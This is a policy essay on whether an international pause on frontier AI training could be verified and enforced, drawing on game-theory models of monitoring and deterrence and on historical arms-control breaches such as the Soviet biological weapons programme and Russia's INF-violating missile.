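These payoffs assume that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Survival is worth 1, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

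Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that complies gets a payoff of 2.5, while one that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile on average when the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

Gan assumes that inspectors have the same chance of discovering an ongoing breach in every month. If they would make m findings a month on average, the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence then requires

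m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383 / w.

With a 12-month window, a detection rate of 0.032 findings a month would make cheating no better than complying, even though inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breach.

The countries will pay for only a limited amount of monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly finding rate, so a rate of 0.032 costs 0.86. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country would pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056. An agreement is possible at the start because deterrence needs a lower rate than that, but it isn't guaranteed, since each country will race if it expects the other to.

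### Deterrence and assurance

At the minimum detection rate that deters cheating, a country that tried to break out would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that is confident in its estimate of its rival's payoffs can accept this, because the rival has no reason to try. A less confident government will want assurance, meaning a low chance that a breakout succeeds, whatever the rival's motives.

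Assurance is much more expensive. Holding a breakout's chance of success to 10% takes a finding rate of ln(10)/12, or 0.19 a month. The countries would pay for a rate of at most 0.056, at which inspectors would catch only 49% of breakouts in time. Monitoring would have to cost less than a third as much for both countries to accept the 10% standard.

Some monitoring above the minimum would provide a margin for error. At 0.032 findings a month, a rival that valued a successful breakout at slightly more than 3.2 would cheat. At 0.056 findings a month, inspectors would deter any rival that valued it at less than about 3.9, but the monitoring would use up everything the countries gained from the pause.

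Nobody knows what finding rate real inspectors could achieve. Koopmanschap and Barten note that how large a site could stay hidden depends on how well intelligence agencies combine their methods, which is hard to estimate from public information. In the earlier example with five detection channels, a careful programme had a 23% chance of being discovered in a year. That would not be enough to deter cheating with these payoffs, even with a 12-month window.

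### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Compute keeps growing during a pause, doubling every six months in Gan's scenario, while both countries' models stay the same. A follower that breaks out later therefore has more chips to close the same capability gap.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Same rate as a chance of discovery over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
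| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 32% |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 36% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 41% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 48% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 55% |

After 18.9 months of the pause, the window falls below 6.9 months, and the finding rate needed to deter a breakout rises above 0.056, the highest rate the countries can afford. Better monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but the countries would rather race than pay for it. Anyone who watched only the gap between the two countries' models would miss this change.

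The date changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
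| Diffusion provides 41% of the follower's initial progress, instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

Each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months, which is a reason to be careful about copying the exit terms of older treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms let a party withdraw with six months' notice. If a country had to wait six months after discovering a breach before it could resume AI research, only six months of the original 12-month window would remain. The agreement needs 6.9 months, so it could not hold even at the start. An AI agreement could keep a long notice period for ordinary withdrawal, but it would need a much faster way to respond to cheating.

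Agreements are harder between close rivals. A follower that copies nothing but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement between these two countries possible, at least at first.

If the countries are equally capable, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead, so the window depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Gan measures this lead in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead would be decisive, no agreement can hold at the baseline monitoring cost. If a decisive lead is 12 months, the agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it is 18 months, until month 22.8.

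The follower also has to worry about a secret advance by the leader. In the main example, Gan keeps the time for answering such an advance fixed at 12 months. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement ends at month 12.4.

Matching the follower's safety research to the leader's extends the agreement because it makes the pause safer. Gan estimates that this could lower the risk under mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8%. Both countries then have more to lose by cheating and are willing to pay for more monitoring.

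Freezing the stock of chips would stop the window from shrinking, but hidden chips would no longer fall as a share of the total. Negotiators would have to decide whether to worry more about a secret cluster or about a country suddenly using its declared chips for forbidden research.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, so the 18.9 months can't be a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The figure is better evidence that the same agreement becomes harder to enforce as compute grows, because the window shrinks in every version he tries that has a window.

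Small differences in what the countries expect from a race can also matter. If the leader expects 55% of strategic control in a race rather than 50%, the follower expects less from both the race and the agreement. The follower then has more to gain from a successful breakout, and the last workable date falls to month 10.8. At 60%, it falls to month 2.9.

The governments in Gan's model also compare expected values correctly, but a real government might underestimate the inspectors or take a bad gamble because it fears falling behind. Monitoring that is barely enough to deter a rational rival provides little protection against such mistakes.

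The 12-month window may be too pessimistic for a small hidden project. Gan's calculation assumes that the cheating country secretly runs its normal research programme at full strength. If it instead had only a tenth of that compute, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, its own research would run at about 32% of normal speed. In the earlier constant-speed example, it would then need about 20 months to catch up instead of 12, assuming it could copy just as quickly. Inspectors would have longer to find the project, though its smaller size would make it harder to detect.

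Gan also assumes that inspectors never report a breach that did not happen. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies repeated games in which players must infer a rival's strategy from its actions. Players punish a rival once a statistical test gives enough evidence of cheating. Such a test will sometimes condemn an honest player or miss a dishonest one.

In Gan's game, a false finding would start a race for no reason. If this has a 10% chance of happening whether or not anyone cheats, the gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.35. The countries will then fund less monitoring, and the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to about month 16.

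Checking doubtful findings would reduce this risk but take time. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency repeats a facility's inventory after some ambiguous findings, a step the agency calls time-consuming and costly. In Gan's example, a one-month recount after each alarm would shorten the agreement by about four months, slightly more than the false alarms would. The recounts might still be worthwhile, since a race that starts by mistake could be catastrophic.

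The assumption I find hardest to accept is that a breakout succeeds as soon as the follower passes the frozen leader. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause. The leader then restarts and still finishes first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research is much slower than the leader's.

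Such a breakout would be decisive only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for example if the follower could use it for a cyberattack that the leader could not recover from. If the follower had to reach the end of the capability range first, its breakout would fail in this simulation even if the leader never responded. How much detection a government needs therefore depends on what its rival could do with a few months' lead.

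### When the threat to restart is not believed

Detection deters cheating in this game only if the follower expects the leader to resume research after a breach. In the main example the leader would resume, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. But racing is worth less as the chance of catastrophe in a race rises, and above 53%, with the other inputs unchanged, the leader does better to wait.

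The risk in Gan's wider scenario is well above that, at 80% if both countries race from the start. A leader that believed this figure would rather let the follower get ahead than join the race. If the follower knew this, it could break out of the agreement without fearing a response, and no amount of monitoring would deter it.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a later race less dangerous. In Gan's scenario, the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. For the first 6.1 months, the countries would need some other penalty or would have to rely on each other's goodwill.

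A lower estimate of the danger makes the threat believable from the start but makes the pause less valuable. With a 28% chance of catastrophe in a race, the countries would pay for so little monitoring that the agreement could hold only until month 0.1. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until month 5.3.

The follower's view of the danger matters too. With the payoffs from the main example, a breakout is not worthwhile if the cheater thinks that advancing alone carries more than a 34% chance of catastrophe. If both governments believed this, they would be in an assurance game, and neither would need the threat of a race to keep it from cheating. The threat fails most seriously when one government thinks it can break out safely and knows that its rival considers a race too dangerous to join.

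### The first defector's gain

Aarne and Petrie use a simpler test to compare agreements that rely on security hardware in AI chips. They ask how much a country would improve its chance of winning by defecting first.

They give mutual cooperation a value of 1, winning the race a value of 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of zero. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a country that defects has probability P of winning, defecting has an expected value of 1.5 × 0.9 × P. This is less than 1 as long as P is below 74%. If the other side detects the breach quickly and responds, the first defector's chance of winning should stay close to 50%, which makes cheating worth less than cooperating.

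The result depends heavily on how much a country wants to win. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%, so even a small head start would make cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI. If defeat is worth half as much as cooperation, the limit in their original example falls from 74% to 61%.

The test is most useful for choosing between two kinds of agreement. In one, the hardware only reports what the chips are doing. If a country cheats, its rival can respond immediately because its own chips can still run any job. In the other, the hardware blocks forbidden jobs. A country that secretly learned to disable the block would then have a large advantage, because its rival's chips would stay blocked until the rival found its own way around the restriction. In Gan's terms, the rival would have a longer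 response delay, and a delay of only two months brings the last workable date forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable. The exception is a breach that could do catastrophic damage or win the race before anyone could respond. Blocking would protect better against such a breach, at least until somebody defeated it. But with nearly continuous reporting, the breach might have to succeed within hours, which they did not find especially plausible in April 2025.

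Reporting has a serious weakness. If an agreement collapsed, both countries could immediately turn all their chips to forbidden research, and the race would be very dangerous. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this prospect might discourage countries from defecting. It could also encourage a country to defect if it expected its rival to be too frightened to respond.

A country with a large lead might refuse to join either kind of agreement. If it has an 80% chance of winning a race, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 in Aarne and Petrie's original example, slightly more than cooperation. It would join if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 17%, or if the follower offered concessions that made cooperation worth more than 1.08.

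## Why rivals seldom accept inspected limits

A government may want its rival's data centres inspected but refuse inspection of its own, because inspectors would learn more than whether it was complying.

Hostile governments do have reasons to accept limits. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies. Both sides may want to avoid war, make it less destructive if it comes, and spend less preparing for it. They need not trust each other, and some of their cooperation may be informal.

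Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why rivals so seldom reach agreements, because a government could prove its compliance by giving the other side enough access. But a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. An agreement has to be transparent enough to expose cheating, yet protect each side's other secrets well enough that its rival would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned.

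### How much inspection is enough, and how much is safe

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly build weapons while another watches it. A period of secret work costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state notices the attempt with probability τ. Success is worth G more to the cheater than punishment, and an agreement saves the two states S in total by avoiding an arms race or a war. Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, the first state can be relied on to comply if

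[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

The right-hand side is the cheater's expected gain. On the left, S is the most the watching state can offer for compliance, and the bracketed term is the chance that the cheater loses S.

Suppose secret work costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, success is worth 50, and the agreement saves 10. Cheating for one period is then worth 4, and a 33% chance of detection is enough to prevent it. If success is worth 80, the necessary chance rises to 67%. Suppose also that inspections good enough to catch more than half of all cheating would reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack. An agreement is then possible when success is worth 50, with a detection chance between 33% and 50%, but not when success is worth 80, because inspections good enough to prevent cheating would lead to an attack.

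Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm. They treat the cost of monitoring as negligible compared with that of arming or war. In Gan's game, monitoring is costly, so agreements can fail even if no secrets leak.

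In that game, deterring a breakout also takes more monitoring the longer a pause lasts. A pause could therefore begin with inspections that both sides considered safe but later need more intrusive ones that they would refuse.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Their most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors.

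The Iraqi office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but inspecting them would have revealed how his guards protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sensitive sites like these. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

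This case complicates Baker and colleagues' suggestion that an AI agreement could treat refusing an inspection as a breach. That rule would be fair only if an honest government could safely admit the inspectors. Otherwise, it would punish a government for protecting an unrelated secret.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and journalists could see a battleship under construction years before it was ready. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so checking compliance would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. An AI laboratory could have a similar reason to refuse inspectors if it was further behind than its rivals thought.

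The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a safer form of inspection for their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s, the United States had proposed visits anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The later proposal gave inspectors access to one missile factory, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Some violations could still have gone undetected, but both sides thought the remaining checks were good enough.

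The Soviet leadership also changed its mind about the danger of inspections, concluding that its military had resisted them largely to hide waste and incompetence. Claims that an inspection would endanger security therefore deserve some scrutiny, including when AI companies make them.

### Whether inspection is the main obstacle

Some critics think the obstacle arises before inspection becomes an issue. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be open to a deal, and that this openness may conflict with each side's wish for the best possible terms. NIPP (2026), drawing on the strategist Colin Gray, doubts that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their aims. If these critics are right, better inspection equipment won't produce an agreement by itself.

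*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three aims that negotiators may pursue together: disarmament, stability and advantage. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking advantage should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so this aim alone doesn't rule out a deal. Their reply is good if some division of power is acceptable to both sides, but it is weaker for AI if each government thinks it could soon gain a decisive advantage that no agreement would give it.

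Coe and Vaynman also say that domestic politics matters mainly because inspections intrusive enough to satisfy one side's hawks are usually unacceptable to the other side. Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible and affect how intrusive their inspections are. The conflict between transparency and security may explain what form an agreement takes better than when it is reached.

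### Which technologies are easier to limit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of 24 weapons technologies, and how widely armed forces and the economy use each one. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
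|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles from about 1970: the technology posed few obstacles to limits | Warships and aircraft: intelligence agencies or restricted visits could check limits |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and later space technology: almost no agreements |

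Missiles show why better surveillance is not always enough to make arms limits possible. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962, but military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and sites. Once the Soviet Union put its missiles in underground silos, the United States could use satellites to tell them apart from space rockets.

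By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and armed forces were using satellites for many more purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Inspectors might have been able to tell spacecraft meant for repair from those meant for sabotage, but the Reagan administration thought inspections would reveal too much about American military and civilian systems.

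Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be at least as difficult, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code and both will be widely used. They call the challenges for AI control "insurmountable". That is too strong for the limits on large training runs discussed here, because their argument concerns military applications, whereas a cap on all large runs would apply whatever the model was for. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from other computing, which is difficult, but wouldn't have to guess whether a general-purpose model would end up in a weapon.

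Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1930s could have made limits on armoured forces much easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. The cost to their economies would have been enormous. A pause on all large training runs is easier to verify for the same reason, and civilians would bear much of the cost.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology is this hard to inspect. Governments could, for example, agree not to use AI for certain cyberattacks and respond to any they detected. They would not need to inspect models, but such an agreement is a poor way to prevent a breakout, because the first visible effect might come after the cheater had taken the lead.

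### What an AI inspection could expose

An AI data centre may hold the secrets of the company that trains models there, its customers and its government. Protecting one kind of secret can make cheating easier:

| What inspectors might see | How a rival could use it | Possible protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Run the model or train it further | Equipment trusted by both sides that returns only a pass or fail | One security flaw could release the whole model |
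| Training code and data | Copy methods that took years to develop | Cryptographic proofs that disclose only the answer | Methods for checking such sensitive work at scale still need development |
| Customers' conversations | Spy on companies and officials | Keep customer traffic from the inspectors | A laboratory could disguise training as customer work |
| Military work | Learn about plans and weaknesses | Move it to separate buildings | Those buildings could house forbidden training |
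| Location and layout | Plan sabotage or an air strike | Limit visitors to agreed rooms | Satellites already show many large sites |

Separate buildings are the most practical of these protections because they need no new technology. Coe and Vaynman note that the nuclear deal with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement could likewise open commercial data centres to inspectors and exempt military ones. This would make inspections safer, but a government could move its best model to an exempt data centre unless the agreement also capped the chips there and included a way to check the cap.

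The missile sensor is a precedent for neutral equipment, but an AI device would face a harder task because it would have to process the secret code or weights to reach its answer. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they propose still have to be built or stress-tested. The Institute for Progress wants the US government and industry to build hardware testbeds, hold prize competitions and construct a fully verifiable data centre. Until such projects succeed, governments have little reason to trust the equipment with their most valuable models.

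A neutral organisation could operate the equipment and report only whether a country had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this would remove the conflict in principle, but both sides would have to trust the organisation to report cheating and keep out spies. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq failed to keep out spies.

Negotiators can therefore already make some coarse checks fairly safe, such as counting chips at commercial sites that do no military work. Neutral equipment and cryptographic proofs may eventually make enough inspection of what those chips compute acceptable, but they do not yet. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification research well suited to joint work between rivals. Developing the equipment together would at least let each side look for weaknesses before relying on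 it.

### What past US-Chinese cooperation suggests

Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, draw on past cooperation to consider what the United States and China could verify together. They argue that verification could widen the range of shared risks on which the two countries can cooperate, because each would have more reason to trust the other. But agreement among researchers doesn't show that either government would admit inspectors.

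Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier US-China dialogues turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that China left a defence hotline unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the spy-balloon dispute of 2023. Answering the hotline would have revealed few secrets, so these failures support the critics who put political willingness before verification.

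Official talks on AI had similar trouble. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that Chinese delegates at an earlier meeting mostly criticised American restrictions, while some Americans complained that the delegation had too many diplomats and general policy officials. In September 2026, the two presidents agreed to a new dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) says neither has verification or enforcement, and they don't amount to arms control. The incident channel was not yet working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

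Contact between researchers has lasted better. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a March 2026 meeting at Fudan University where Chinese scholars and the US-based Safe AI Forum compared rules for frontier AI. Such meetings can help lead to an agreement, but they reveal far less than an inspection would.

Even talks about safety tests can reveal sensitive information. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises the United States and China not to explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, and not to share specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes a modest approach, "AI safety in parallel", with broader talks as a fallback if governments judge direct technical exchange too risky, but neither kind of exchange would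 show whether a country was obeying a limit on the pace of AI development.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear inspections are the best evidence that rivals can accept intrusive checks on technology with civilian uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to see inside. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments could accept inspections because nuclear plants have few uses and usually stand apart from other military and industrial activity. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

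AI inspectors would have access to model weights, which are much easier to steal than a reactor or plutonium. A reactor is too large to carry away, and missing plutonium leaves a shortage that inspectors can measure, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original unchanged. Anyone with enough chips can use the copy, so an AI inspection could give a rival the capability that the agreement was meant to limit.

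Limits on AI would also affect far more of the economy than limits on uranium enrichment do. A government can accept controls on enrichment without restricting the software that its hospitals, banks and engineers use. A broad limit on AI development would delay improvements for all of them, which gives even an honest government more reason to seek exemptions.

Private ownership could help or hinder inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect visits to civilian companies' sites to be safer than visits to military ones, as long as those companies have no role in national security. But AI companies guard their methods from each other. Vaynman and Volpe report that, during negotiations over the 1993 ban on chemical weapons, the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets. AI companies would probably do the same, and some also work for the military, which would further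 complicate inspections.

Nuclear inspectors also have a more stable target. For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency has used eight kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed for a first bomb. As better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given AI model, AI inspectors would have to enter many smaller sites, and more of these would be in buildings that also house unrelated work. Each time the limit was revised, rivals would argue again over what inspectors may see.

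## What happened to arms limits when a party cheated

The fear that one cheat makes everyone else's restraint pointless is much older than AI. Soviet leaders signed a ban on biological weapons while expanding their own programme, and Russia built a missile it had promised not to build. Such cases can be compared by asking what the parties limited, how they checked compliance, who cheated and by how much, how long the others took to find out, and what then happened to the limit and to the countries that had kept it.

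### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, making or keeping biological weapons. The United States had already announced the end of its own programme in November 1969 and was destroying its stocks. Britain's draft of the treaty also banned research and provided for on-site checks. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, so the parties had no right to inspect anything.

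At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The work became illegal in March 1975, when the convention came into force. The programme eventually occupied 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind. At least seven or eight plants kept production capacity in reserve. Together they could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order, so the Soviet Union could have armed itself quickly without keeping a large stockpile.

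Western governments had grounds for suspicion from 1979, when anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Convincing evidence came only in October 1989, when the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been breaking the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 14 years.

The Soviet biological weapons programme continued after it was discovered. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it up to 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but he left the responsible officers in their jobs. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories, then dragged out the talks until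 they ended in 1996. American and European money helped convert the civilian plants, and foreigners gained access to them. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, and Leitenberg wrote that outsiders had no way of knowing whether the work continued there. NDU Press (2016) reports that senior Russian officials have lied about the programme since Vladimir Putin became president.

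The United States never restarted its biological weapons programme. Its nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, and Soviet delivery systems could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. Europe and China were in range, so the Soviet breach put them in more danger than the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force but has no inspectors, so inspection doesn't explain why other countries' restraint survived.

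The honest side also acted very foolishly. After November 1969, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the messages had not affected the decision to cheat. They could easily have affected it if Soviet leaders had been willing to give up the weapons but feared being the only ones to do so.

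### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed in 1972, limited defences against nuclear missiles. Large radars are the slowest part of such a defence to build, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Each side relied on its own satellites to check that the other was complying.

In 1983, American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of miles inside the Soviet border. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, it stood ten storeys high, had been under construction for several years, and was due to start operating in 1987. The United States therefore had about four years to respond.

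People disagreed about how much the alleged Soviet violations mattered. In January 1984, the White House accused the Soviet Union of breaking several treaty commitments, and the press report *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* called a radar in Siberia the most serious violation. In March, the Federation of American Scientists argued that even if every charge were true, the strategic effect would be "not much", since the United States had 5,000 warheads on submarines that the Soviet Union could hardly attack. Robert Gates of the CIA, quoted in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, questioned the value of a defence that depended on a few vulnerable radars, but he also worried that the Soviet Union might deploy a defence across the whole country.

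Soviet officials claimed that the radar tracked objects in space, but by December 1986 they privately acknowledged that it broke the treaty. An internal paper, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, recorded that Washington would accept only the radar's dismantling, and included a counter-accusation about a new American radar in Greenland. Similar counter-accusations appear in later cases.

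The Soviet Union stopped building the radar in October 1987. In July 1988, Powell told Ronald Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that his advisers were split over whether to declare the radar a "material breach", which could have justified suspending the treaty. Later that month, the Soviet government offered to dismantle the radar while still denying a violation. The Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* linked the offer to the American debate over declaring a breach. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which gave instructions for a review of the treaty, made dismantling the radar a main American aim.

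In October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, told his parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The United States had taken a few years to find the radar and another six to get an admission. It kept to the treaty throughout and lost nothing by doing so, because the radar never went into service. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States lawfully withdrew to build defences against countries such as North Korea.

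### Russia's banned missile

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. They destroyed more than 2,600. Inspectors checked the destruction, but their right to visit ended in 2001, and each side then relied on satellites and other intelligence.

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* gives the official American account of the violation. Russia began secretly developing the 9M729 cruise missile, probably by the mid-2000s. The INF Treaty allowed tests beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 far beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at less than 500 km. Either kind of test could look legal alone, but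 together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

Russia first tested the missile in 2008, according to the Arms Control Association, and American intelligence noticed suspicious activity that year. The Obama administration briefed Congress in late 2011 and raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 (Congressional Research Service, 2014), then formally declared a violation of the INF Treaty in July 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* offers two explanations for the six-year delay: intelligence analysts argued for a long time, or the early tests stayed within the treaty's limit.

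Russia denied everything and asked for details, which Coats saw as an attempt to learn how the Americans had found out. It did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States published its name in late 2017. Russia had deployed the missile in December 2016 and had several battalions in the field by late 2018.

The American response was slow. The treaty's commission for compliance disputes met in 2016 and 2017 without result. In December 2017, the Trump administration announced sanctions on the companies involved and started research into a similar missile. The treaty permitted such research. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes a last meeting in January 2019, at which Russia reportedly offered to display the missile. The Americans refused because looking at a missile doesn't show how far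 it can fly, and they demanded that Russia destroy it.

The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019. It blamed Russia's violation, but Trump also wanted missiles to match those of China, which had never joined. Russia's breach may therefore not have been enough by itself to end the treaty. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States tested a ground-launched missile that flew more than 500 km.

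James Mattis said in 2017, shortly before he became defence secretary, that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". The United States still had cruise missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not limit. European countries had more to fear, since the new missile could reach most of them.

Russia later used the 9M729 in war. The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* reports Ukrainian statements that Russia fired the missile twice in 2022 and 23 times between August and October 2025. Ukrainian prosecutors say one flew more than 1,200 km. The missile was therefore more useful to Russia than its opponents might have hoped, though Russia could have built it legally after the treaty ended in 2019. Russia has also fired the Oreshnik, another missile the treaty would have banned.

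### Iraq and North Korea

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. Until 1991, the agency mostly checked material and buildings that a country had declared.

After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors regularly visited declared buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre while secret work went on elsewhere on the same site. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to take highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the inspectors had been checking and use it to make one bomb, but the Gulf War interrupted the plan.

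Iraq's defeat gave the agency far stronger powers than the treaty did, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. Finding the programme had taken about nine years and a war. Iraq kept its plan for the reactor fuel hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August 1995, by which time inspectors had dismantled much of the programme.

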